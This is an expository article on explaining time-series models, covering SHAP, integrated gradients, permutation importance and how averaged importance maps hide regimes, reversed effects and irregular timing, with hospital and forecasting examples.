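# Global and Per-Timestep Explanations of Temporal Models: What Averaged Importance Maps Hide

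## Global and local explanations of a model that reads sequences

A temporal model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a sequence. Hospitals, grid operators and weather services use such models on measurements that arrive at regular intervals. A language model is also a temporal model, because it processes text in order. Many of these models are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can tell from the parameters alone why one output was high and another low. The field of explainable AI has produced many methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

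Such numbers can describe one prediction or summarise a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The choice matters for sequences because a model may rely on one input early on and another later, and a dataset-wide summary can blur effects that depend on the event or context, as *INSIGHTS* (2026) notes.

### A hospital model

Suppose an intensive care unit records four vital signs every hour: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Every hour, a model takes the last 24 values of each and outputs a risk score, the probability that the patient will die within the next 24 hours. A cell is the value of one variable at one time step, so each score is computed from 4 × 24 = 96 cells.

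This is a simplified version of a real task. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) built a public benchmark from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, using 17 physiological variables. In one task, a model predicts every hour, starting at the fourth hour after admission, whether the patient will die in the next 24 hours. In another, the model uses the first 48 hours of a stay to make a single prediction of whether the patient will die before leaving hospital.

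The two tasks need different explanations. When the whole sequence has one label, the model makes one prediction per intensive care stay, 21,139 in all, and each stay has only one moment to explain. The hourly task has 3,431,622 predictions, and the reasons for a patient's score can change from one prediction to the next. Pooling these predictions also weights patients unevenly, because someone who stays ten days supplies about five times as many as someone who stays two.

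### Attributions, local and global

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to one output of a model. For a single risk score, the attributions fill a grid of 4 variables by 24 hours. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) defines attributions for time series as such a matrix. It separates signed methods, where a negative entry means that the cell lowered the output, from unsigned methods, which give only the size of the effect.

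The grid for one prediction is a local explanation. A global explanation summarises what the model relies on over a whole dataset, and the simplest way to get one is to average many local ones. If the result gives each variable, or each position in the input, a single score that applies at every moment, it is a static importance map. For example, it might give blood pressure 0.4 and heart rate 0.3. Most explanation work on time-series classifiers has been local, according to *L2GTX* (2026), and there are still few methods for global explanation.

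### Removing an input

Most methods measure a cell's contribution by comparing the model's actual output with the output it would have given without that cell. A neural network usually cannot accept a blank input, so a reference value, called the baseline, replaces the cell. The baseline may be a fixed number such as zero or the variable's average, a draw from other patients' records, or a draw only from patients who match this one on the remaining cells. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that unrestricted and matched draws agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, and heart rates in successive hours are far from independent.

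Unrestricted draws can also produce records that no patient could have. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where such draws can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. In hospital data, they could produce a heart rate of 140 at two o'clock, 62 at three and 141 at four. Such inputs lie outside the data support, the set of inputs that can occur in the real data, and the model's output for them may mean little.

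*Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) observes that fixed values are also a problem, because it is hard to define a value that carries no information in a time series. Experimenters have tried zero, the mean and the inverse of the series. If the hospital has rescaled each variable to have mean zero, as is common, a baseline of zero represents an average reading, which is much more reassuring than a missing one.

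### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on dividing a team's earnings among its members. For a model, an input's Shapley value is the average effect of revealing that input on the output, over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

Take two inputs and some invented numbers. With heart rate and blood pressure both at baseline the risk is 2%. The patient's fast heart rate alone raises it to 5%, the low blood pressure alone to 8%, and both together to 20%. Reveal heart rate first and it adds 3 points, after which blood pressure adds 15. Reveal blood pressure first and it adds 6, after which heart rate adds 12. Heart rate therefore gets (3 + 12) / 2 = 7.5 points and blood pressure (15 + 6) / 2 = 10.5, and the two add up to the 18 points between baseline and actual risk. In general, for input i out of d inputs,

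φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the two-input example it is one half each time.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate these values, usually starting from the model's average prediction. For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's value is its weight times the difference between the input and its average. Anything more complicated takes far more computation. The 96 cells of the hospital model form 2⁹⁶ sets, roughly 8 × 10²⁸, so in practice software samples some of the orders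 at random or exploits the model's structure.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in an input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, with all inputs changing together. These attributions also add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. The paper reports that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

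Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). The first input is the smaller one all along the straight path between them, so integrated gradients give it the entire credit of 1, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

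The baseline matters as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to the product of two inputs at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs get equal credit, and with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. If the inputs were a patient's heart rate and blood pressure, the first baseline would compare the patient with someone whose heart rate and blood pressure are both normal, and the second with someone who has the same fast heart rate but normal blood pressure. Both attributions are correct, but a reader who does not know the baseline cannot tell which comparison they are based on.

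### Permutation importance

Permutation importance skips the single prediction altogether. The analyst shuffles one variable's values across the dataset, leaves everything else alone and records how much the model's error rises. The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio:

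reliance = error with the variable shuffled / original error

A value of 2 means shuffling the variable doubles the error, and 1 means the model does not rely on the variable for its accuracy. With sequences, the analyst must also decide what to shuffle. Swapping whole 24-hour heart-rate traces between patients gives one score for heart rate, while swapping only the value from three hours ago gives a score for that hour. The score for a single hour will probably be small, because the model can still use the values from the hours on either side.

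### Four time axes

"Importance over time" can mean at least four things for the hospital model.

Input lag is how far back in the window a value lies, here from 0 to 23 hours. Prediction time is the moment at which the model produces its score. The two are easy to mix up because one reading appears in many windows. A drop in blood pressure at 14:00 sits at lag 0 for the 14:00 score and at lag 6 for the 20:00 score, and by 14:00 the next day it has left the window. If that drop keeps the score high all night, its importance moves to longer lags as the night goes on.

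The forecast horizon is the time between when a prediction is made and the time it is about. The risk score has only one horizon, but a hospital might also want the risk within 6 hours and within 12 hours, and breathing rate could matter more for one of these predictions than for the other. Forecasting models often predict many steps at once. *NVExplain* (2026) describes them as functions from a window of past steps to a series of future steps, and attributes the output at each horizon to past inputs separately.

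Another relevant date is when the hospital retrains the model. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of hospital data to predict how long surgical procedures last, then followed it through the next three years without retraining it. They calculated how much each input contributed to its error. An input about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, lowered the error at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually raised the error, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one procedure took. Since the model was not retrained, this was a change along prediction time, measured in years instead of hours.

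Yearly retraining would have made changes in variable importance harder to interpret. Fisher and colleagues show that models that fit the same data almost equally well can rely on different variables. If blood pressure loses importance between the 2025 model and the 2026 model, the patients may have changed, or training may have produced a different model that fits about as well.

### The full table, and what familiar plots do to it

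For a model that is not retrained, φ(i, k, t, h) denotes the attribution of variable i at lag k in the prediction made at time t for horizon h. With four variables and 24 lags, a patient with 48 hourly predictions at three horizons has 4 × 24 × 48 × 3 = 13,824 attributions. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes a table of this kind for forecasting models, with an entry for every sample, lag, variable, horizon and target. It then averages absolute values to get a profile over lags, which shows when a variable matters, and a profile over horizons, which shows how much it matters.

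Other common plots are also slices or averages of the table:

| Plot | Axes it keeps | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of one prediction | variable, lag | fixed at one patient, prediction time and horizon |
| Timeline of one stay | variable, prediction time | summed over lags, for one patient and horizon |
| Lag profile | variable, lag | averaged over patients, prediction times and horizons |
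| Horizon profile | variable, horizon | averaged over patients, prediction times and lags |
| Beeswarm plot, one dot per prediction | variable | summed over lags; the order of predictions is lost |
| Bar chart of importance | variable | averaged over everything else |

A time-indexed explanation keeps at least one time axis. The lag profile does this, but it is also a static importance map because it is the same at 3 a.m. on the first day as at 3 a.m. on the fifth. The bar chart has no time axis. Lundberg and colleagues compared a bar chart with a beeswarm plot for a model of death risk in 14,407 people, and the beeswarm plot showed that some inputs with low average importance strongly affected the predicted risk for a few people.

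Zhao and colleagues point out that adding up a variable's cell values over time does not generally give the value of the whole variable, because the two calculations reveal the inputs in different groupings. For example, a rule might give 1 if heart rate was high in both of the last two hours and blood pressure is low now, and 0 otherwise, with normal readings as the baseline. All three cells are necessary, so each has a Shapley value of one third, and heart rate totals two thirds. If each variable is instead treated as a single input, revealed all at once, heart rate and blood pressure get one half each.

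### Two roads to a global score

One way to explain a model globally is to average its local attributions, which requires deciding how to treat their signs. If heart rate adds 6 points to one patient's risk and takes 6 off another's, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 6. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both methods to select inputs. Taking the absolute value of the average gives less weight to inputs whose effect changes direction, while averaging the absolute values favors inputs with large effects in either direction. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026) face the same choice one step earlier, when they sum each variable's attributions over time before averaging over samples. Their scores showed that weather data added little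 to predictions of radio link failure, and a model without those inputs had half the parameters and performed better.

Permutation importance and SAGE take the other approach and measure accuracy directly. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula with v(S) set to the reduction in the model's average error when it has only the inputs in S, compared with always predicting the mean.

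Averaging the size of local attributions can give a different result from shuffling an input and measuring the change in accuracy. If a model has fitted noise in the oxygen readings, its score moves up and down with them, so the average size of their attributions is large, but shuffling the readings does not reduce accuracy and may even improve it. The results differ because the attributions explain the model's output, while shuffling measures its error. Covert and colleagues prove that a SAGE value equals the average, over the dataset, of local Shapley values for the error. Frye and colleagues get a similar link by explaining the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The signed averages then add up to the model's accuracy beyond what it would achieve with no inputs. Positive and negative values can safely cancel in these averages because a positive value always means that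 the input pushed the model towards the right answer.

Accuracy-based scores can underrate inputs that carry overlapping information. An ablation study retrains the model without one input and records the loss in accuracy. Covert and colleagues note that this would make two perfectly correlated inputs look unimportant even if together they carried most of the information. Two blood pressure readings taken an hour apart are nearly such a pair.

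## What an average over time removes, worked out in numbers

Each input can have the same average importance in two models even when the models rely on different inputs at a given hour. The information lost by averaging is easy to measure in models small enough to work out by hand, because we can compare the average with the correct explanation for every hour.

### A rare regime

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model outputs x₁ in 90% of hours and x₂ in the other 10%. A regime is a period or type of situation in which a model relies on the same inputs in the same way, so this model has a common regime and a rare one.

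If the analyst knows which regime each hour belongs to, the attributions are simple. Both inputs average zero, so in a common hour x₁ gets +1 or −1 and x₂ gets 0. In a rare hour x₂ gets +1 or −1 and x₁ gets 0. The mean absolute attributions are therefore

x₁: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

x₂: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

On a bar chart, x₂ would look like a minor input that a hospital could stop measuring. If it did, the model would have no useful input in one hour out of ten, and those might be the hours when patients deteriorate.

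A score of 0.1 would also fit a model that gives x₂ a small weight in every hour. Lundberg and colleagues describe the problem as merging the size of an effect with how common it is. In their model of death risk, the rare large effects all raised the risk, because many abnormal test results can shorten a life but few can lengthen it much.

Usually the model has to infer the regime from another input, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator. Let r be 1 in a common hour and 0 in a rare one, so that the output is r·x₁ + (1 − r)·x₂, and let r have its own Shapley value. If draws from the whole dataset replace the missing inputs, the mean absolute Shapley values are:

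| Hours | x₁ | x₂ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The overall scores of x₁ and x₂ are the same as before, but the hourly explanations are less clear. In a rare hour, x₁ gets a score of 0.45 although the output does not depend on it, because the baseline is a dataset in which x₁ usually determines the output. Explaining each hour separately therefore only partly recovers the rare regime, unless the baseline comes from the same regime.

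Lundberg and colleagues found a short-lived problem in their model of how long surgical procedures last. When they plotted each input's contribution to the model's error over time, the plot for general anesthesia spiked soon after the training period. The cause was a temporary configuration fault in the medical records system that nobody had noticed. They also deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms two-thirds of the way through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms showed when it began.

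### A reversed effect

For a linear model, the average of Lundberg and Lee's attribution, slope times (value minus mean), is

w × (mean of x − mean of x) = 0

whatever the slope w is. The absolute average avoids this, since it equals the size of w times the typical distance of x from its mean, but it loses the sign of w.

Compare a model whose slope is always 2 with one whose slope is +2 in even hours and −2 in odd hours:

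| Hour | Input | Attribution, steady slope | Attribution, alternating slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Signed average | | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute average | | 2 | 2 |

The two models make opposite predictions half the time, but neither average distinguishes them. A plot of attribution against input value would show the difference, because the steady model's points lie on one rising line and the alternating model's points form an X.

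The effect of temperature on electricity demand reverses in this way. Suppose each extra degree lowers demand by 2 megawatts in winter, when people heat their homes, and raises it by 2 megawatts in summer, when they cool them. If winter is on average 10 degrees colder than the yearly mean and summer 10 degrees warmer, the average attribution of temperature is +20 megawatts in both seasons. A reader could easily conclude that warm weather raises demand all year.

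*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes printing a direction next to each importance score. The method takes the inputs with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, rescales them and the model's output to a standard deviation of 1, fits a linear regression to the output, and reports the coefficients. For the models above, the coefficient would be 1 with the steady slope and 0 with the alternating one. But the paper also proves that an input can have high importance and a zero coefficient in a model that never changes, for example if the output depends on the input's square. A zero coefficient next to a high importance score therefore means only that the effect has no single direction, which may be because it changes over time or because it is U-shaped.

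Effects can cancel within a single attribution, even before averaging over time. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂, which is its own effect plus half of the joint term. When x₂ is −1, these two parts cancel, even though raising x₁ from −1 to +1 would lower the output from 0 to −2. The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ is 1. Averaging the absolute value of each part separately and adding the results, one of the alternatives in the paper, gives 2.

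### Events that do not keep to the clock

Suppose an alarm goes off once a day, with equal probability at each of the 24 hours, and the model predicts it from a single reading taken three hours earlier. That reading gets an attribution of 1 and all others get 0. Each clock hour contains the decisive reading on one day in 24, so the average attribution is 1/24, or about 0.04, at every hour. The map is flat, as it would be for a model that uses all 24 readings equally. If the analyst instead counts hours backwards from each alarm, the average attribution is 1 at three hours before the alarm and 0 everywhere else.

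A map over input lags can blur in the same way, because each reading moves from lag 0 to lag 23 as the window advances. If the same reading is the only one that matters in all 24 predictions, each lag gets an average importance of 1/24. Zhao and colleagues computed lag profiles for forecasting models on weather, oil temperature and exchange rate data, and most of the profiles were nearly uniform. Such an average could mean that the models used the whole window evenly or that they reacted to events at different lags in different windows.

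Neuroscientists have long had this problem. They average recordings of brain activity over many trials to remove noise. *Variance Based Measure for Optimization of Parametric Realignment Algorithms* points out that this assumes the response always comes at the same delay after the event. If the delay varies, the peaks do not line up and the average is too flat. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* warns that the distortion is worse when researchers compare two experimental conditions, because the timing may vary more in one of them.

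Mattes, Porth and colleagues (2023), in *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions*, measured how much averaging can distort a comparison between two conditions. Shortly after people make a mistake, their brain activity shows a negative wave, which is larger on average when they are asked to be accurate than when they are asked to be fast. Researchers had usually concluded that people who try to be accurate process their errors more thoroughly. Among 52 participants, the averaged peak was −13.1 microvolts under the accuracy instruction and −8.4 under the speed instruction. However, the timing of the peak varied about a quarter more from trial to trial under the speed instruction, which flattened the speed average. People also made fewer errors under the accuracy instruction, about 27 each compared with 87, so the accuracy average contained more noise,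 which exaggerates peaks. When the researchers controlled for both factors, the standardised difference fell from 0.72 to 0.06, though they caution that a small real difference may remain.

Both errors can occur when reading importance maps. A lower peak in one hospital's map may mean that events there happen at less regular times, and the tallest bar in a map made from a few dozen windows is probably that tall partly by chance.

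One remedy is to pool events instead of clock positions. *L2GTX* breaks each series into rises, falls, peaks and troughs, groups similar ones across the dataset, and reports the mean and standard deviation of their timing. If one group held events spread evenly over hours 0 to 23, its summary would be 11.5 ± 6.9 hours. The mean would be useless, but the reader could at least tell from the large standard deviation that the timing is irregular.

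### Lags and horizons in a single score

Suppose the hospital predicts risk both 6 and 12 hours ahead, with these mean absolute attributions:

| Variable | 6 hours ahead | 12 hours ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The averages are equal, but breathing rate matters far more for the shorter forecast and blood pressure for the longer one.

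To measure how much this affects real rankings, Zhao and colleagues added up each variable's importance from the first forecast step onwards and recorded the step from which the ranking stayed close to the one for all 24 steps. For a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, this was step 1 on the oil temperature data and step 17 on the weather data. A ranking averaged over the whole forecast would therefore describe the early steps well on the oil data but badly on the weather data. They trained each model only once, so another training run might give different steps.

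Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator*, show that an average can preserve differences over time. Their neural network uses the previous 36 months of data from a climate simulation to predict sea surface temperature in the North Atlantic 1, 6 and 9 months ahead. They averaged the attributions over the whole training set but kept the 36 input months and the three forecast horizons separate. The latest month stood out at every horizon, and earlier months gained influence as the horizon grew. A single score for each location would have hidden this. They also averaged positive and negative attributions separately so that the two could not cancel.

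### Variation between times and within a time

A standard identity, the law of total variance, divides the spread of attributions into two parts. If φ is an attribution and T is the time it belongs to,

Var(φ) = Var(E[φ | T]) + E[Var(φ | T)]

The variance of the per-timestep averages measures how much importance changes over time. The variance within each timestep, averaged over all timesteps, measures how much importance differs between predictions made at the same time.

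Two hypothetical hospitals each make as many predictions by day as at night. In hospital A, heart rate has an attribution of 1 for every patient by day and 5 for every patient at night. In hospital B, it has an attribution of 1 for half of the patients and 5 for the other half, both by day and at night. Both hospitals have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, but all of the variance is between day and night in A and between patients at the same time in B. *DynSurvX* (2026), a method for models that keep updating a patient's survival prediction, averages attributions over patients separately at each prediction time. Such an average would recover the whole pattern in hospital A. In hospital B, it would be 3 at both times, although no patient has an attribution of 3.

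The result depends on the choice of time axis. With the daily alarms, the attribution at any clock hour is 1 on one day in 24 and 0 on the others, so its variance is 1/24 × 23/24, or about 0.04. All of this variance is within groups when the attributions are grouped by clock hour, and between groups when they are grouped by hours before the alarm. Little variation between clock hours is therefore weak evidence that the model treats its inputs the same way at all times.

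The variance split also depends on the choice of φ. In the model with the alternating slope, half of the attributions in each hour are +2 and half are −2, so every hour averages zero and the whole variance of 4 is within hours. The same is true of the steady model. If φ is the slope instead, the steady model has no variance and the alternating model has a variance of 4, all of it between hours.

Attributions can also change over time when the model's behaviour does not. If the model has a fixed slope of 2 for heart rate, and heart rate differs from its mean by 1 unit at night and 2 units by day, the mean absolute attribution is 2 at night and 4 by day. The difference comes entirely from the larger variation in heart rate by day.

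*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the identity for effects pooled over an interval of an input's range. The pooled variance equals the average of the variances at each point plus the amount by which the mean moves across the interval. Wide intervals hide this movement, and narrow ones contain too little data. In a test with 60 samples, five equal intervals gave a biased estimate and fifty gave a noisy one. Dividing a hospital stay into periods and averaging within each involves the same trade-off.

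### Aggregation bias

The term for a global explanation that misrepresents individual cases because it averages different effects is aggregation bias. Much of the research on it concerns partial dependence plots, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for heart rate, an analyst sets heart rate to 60 in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for 61, 62 and so on:

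PD(z) = (1/n) Σ f(z, other inputs of record i)

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, draw a separate line for each record before any averaging. They call these lines individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, and the partial dependence plot is their average. To show the difference, they simulated 1,000 records from

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · [x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

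where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the inputs vary evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is −5 when x₃ is negative and +5 when it is not. They trained a collection of decision trees on these records, and its partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, while the individual curves clearly rose or fell. If x₃ were the time of day, with negative values for night, this would be a reversed effect.

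A plot can have aggregation bias even when its horizontal axis is time. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) plots a model's predicted bicycle rentals by hour of the day. The curve has a different shape on working days than on days off, but averaging over all days hides this difference.

In such cases the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) proves that once the curves are shifted to a common average height, their spread comes only from interactions. If the spread is zero, every shifted curve is identical to the average. An effect that changes over time is an interaction with time, or with whatever input indicates the current regime.

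Individual curves show that an effect varies but not which other input causes the variation. Computing them also involves changing one input while holding the rest fixed, which in time series can easily produce inputs outside the data support.

A measure of spread can also miss the input that causes the switch. Gkolemis and colleagues analyse the same formula with local slopes, the change in output for a small change in one input. For x₂, the average slope is zero and the standard deviation is 5, which correctly shows two opposite effects. For x₃, both numbers are zero, and they conclude that x₃ is unrelated to the output because they count the switching term as part of the effect of x₂. Yet the output jumps by 10x₂ when x₃ crosses zero, a regime switch that the slopes for x₃ don't show.

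### The case for averaging

Local attributions can differ because the correct explanation changes or because the estimates are noisy, and averaging helps with noise. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove that the average of several explanations is no farther from the correct one than the individual explanations are on average. They combine different methods applied to a single input, so there is only one correct explanation. The result extends to many hours if the same explanation is correct in all of them. In the rare-regime model, the correct explanation changes between hours, so the average attribution of 0.9 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂ is wrong in every hour. The median would be 1 and 0, which is right in the common hours but leaves out x₂.

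Suppose that a variable's true attribution is 0.2 and that each local estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate is of little use because the standard deviation is five times the true attribution. The average of 2,400 estimates has a standard error of 1/√2,400, or about 0.02, so the effect is clear. If the analyst divides the same data by hour of the day, each of the 24 averages uses 100 estimates and has a standard error of 0.1. Even if the true attribution were the same all day, about one of the 24 averages would differ from it by more than two standard errors by chance. In practice, successive 24-hour windows share 23 hours, so their errors are not independent and averaging reduces noise more slowly.

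Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of their SAGE estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Zhao and colleagues found that the four most important variables in their forecasting models were clear after a few dozen windows, well before the individual scores had settled. But an average over time cannot remove errors the model learned in training. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that an input with no real effect may get a non-zero Shapley value by chance, especially on small datasets, and that averaging over several retrained models could cancel this out.

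Some questions are also about overall reliance, such as which sensors to buy or which inputs to check first when a model performs badly. Covert and colleagues report that SAGE can help find corrupted inputs in that situation. Suppose that the rare-regime model is always right and that it replaces any missing input with its average, zero. Losing x₁ then adds 0.9 to the mean squared error, and losing x₂ adds 0.1. These increases equal the average importance scores, so the bar chart is correct for someone who cares equally about every hour. If an error in a rare hour counts ten times as much, losing x₁ still adds 0.9 to the weighted error but losing x₂ adds 1.0, which reverses the ranking.

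### When averaging loses nothing

An average effect curve is accurate for every record if the prediction is a sum of two parts,

f(x) = g(input of interest) + h(all other inputs, including time)

The individual curves are then parallel, and the average has the same shape as each of them. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) applies the rule more loosely, calling the average a useful summary if the curves follow a similar pattern. *General Pitfalls* gives an example of both cases in one model, which adds 3x₁ to a term in which the effect of x₂ reverses. The curves for x₁ all rise with little variation, so averaging them loses little information, while the average for x₂ shows almost no effect.

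Importance scores depend on how much the inputs vary as well as on how the model responds to them, so they need a further condition. If the prediction is a sum of this kind and the input has the same distribution at all times, the input's mean absolute attribution is the same at all times, and averaging over time removes only noise. Unlike the curve, the score does not show whether the effect is positive, negative or U-shaped.

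For a map over clock hours or lags, the events that matter must also stay at the same position on that axis. With several forecast horizons, averaging preserves the ranking of variables if the importance of every variable shrinks by the same factor. For example, if two variables score 0.8 and 0.4 at 6 hours and 0.4 and 0.2 at 12 hours, their averages are 0.6 and 0.3. These averages keep the order and the ratio but don't show that both variables matter half as much for the longer forecast.

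## What has been proved about the limits of both kinds of map

The losses in the previous section came from averaging attributions that were individually correct. Local attributions can also be misleading on their own, and keeping every time step separate does not fix that. Several papers prove this for SHAP and related methods, but they propose opposite remedies.

### A variable that scores zero everywhere

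Analysts often drop the variables with the lowest average absolute SHAP values. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove a variable that affects the output, even when its average is exactly zero. The main example is a function of two inputs, with data that lie on a ring. The output changes with the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

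A smaller example with the same fault is easy to check by hand. Two inputs can each be −1, 0 or 1, and in the data exactly one of them is non-zero. That leaves four possible records, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are equally common. The model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²)

Whenever x₁ is non-zero in the data, x₂ is zero, so the output equals x₁ in every record. For the record (1, 0), unrestricted draws from the data give these average outputs:

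| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ only | −1 |
| x₂ only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

The −1 is an average over the draws for x₂. Half of them are 0, which gives an output of 1, and the other half are 1 or −1, which gives −3. Revealing x₁ first therefore lowers the output by 1, and revealing it second raises the output by 1. Its SHAP value is 0, and the whole attribution goes to x₂. The same calculation gives x₁ a value of 0 in the other three records. Even a separate map for every record would show x₁ as irrelevant, although the output equals x₁ on these data.

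This happens because SHAP evaluates the model at combinations such as (1, 1), which lie outside the data support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose outputs there that cancel the visible effect. Their result shows that such models exist, but it does not show that training often produces them. Training data do not determine a model's behaviour outside the support, though, and the paper notes that earlier researchers used this freedom to make an unfair model look fair.

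### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as every combination of values that the inputs take individually. They prove that a variable's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the output never depends on that variable there. In the small example, the SHAP value of x₁ at (1, 1) is −2, which shows that the output depends on x₁.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately, then compute SHAP values on the shuffled records and average their absolute values. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled records have two non-zero inputs, and the average for x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5.

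In practice the average will be small rather than exactly zero. For a model with d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, the paper proves that if the average is at most ε, some function that ignores the variable has a mean squared difference from the model of less than

d² × ε

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular procedure for estimating SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error. The hospital model has 96 inputs, so d² is 9,216. Since the squared difference can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless the average SHAP value is below about 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points of risk. The bound also applies only to the average error on shuffled records, and the error on real patients could be larger.

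That difference matters for an autocorrelated series, because each hour is a separate column. Suppose heart rate has a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, and its correlation with the previous hour is 0.95, falling by the same factor with each further hour. Shuffling raises the standard deviation of the hourly change from about 5 beats per minute to 21, and lowers that of the 24-hour average from about 12 to 3. The shuffled data therefore contain many records that jump up and down every hour, and almost none in which heart rate stays high all day.

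Permutation importance can overrate correlated inputs. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, and measured permutation importance. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three independent inputs with the same true weight, while linear models ranked them correctly. The paper attributes the difference to shuffling, which it argues forces flexible models to extrapolate beyond their training data.

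Column shuffling therefore tends to keep variables that could be dropped. If a variable's SHAP value is zero on the whole extended support, it is safe to drop for real patients too, because their records are part of that support. However, a large average after shuffling may only reflect how the model extrapolates.

Shuffling longer pieces of a time series preserves more of the correlations within it. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) argues that permuting single time steps ignores these correlations, and it scores time windows instead. Swapping whole 24-hour traces between patients would preserve each variable's autocorrelation, though it could still pair one patient's fast heart rate with another's slow breathing. The theorem covers columns shuffled one at a time, so extending its guarantee to whole traces would require a new proof.

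### Local scores that depend on distant patients

A patient's SHAP values can also change when the relationship between measurements and outcome stays the same for similar patients. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated two datasets, each with three groups of patients and two measurements per patient. In the first, the outcome for everyone was X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, the formula was X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C and unchanged for groups A and B. The researchers trained networks on both datasets and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A. The SHAP value of X₁ was higher for the second dataset, and that of X₂ was negative instead of positive. The same changes appeared when they replaced the networks with the exact formulas, which are identical around that patient.

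The reason is that SHAP compares each prediction with an average over the dataset. For a model with a single input, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. If a patient's predicted risk is 5% and the average is 3%, the SHAP value is +2 percentage points. If the model then assigns much higher risks to a distant group, raising the average to 8%, the same input has a SHAP value of −3 points.

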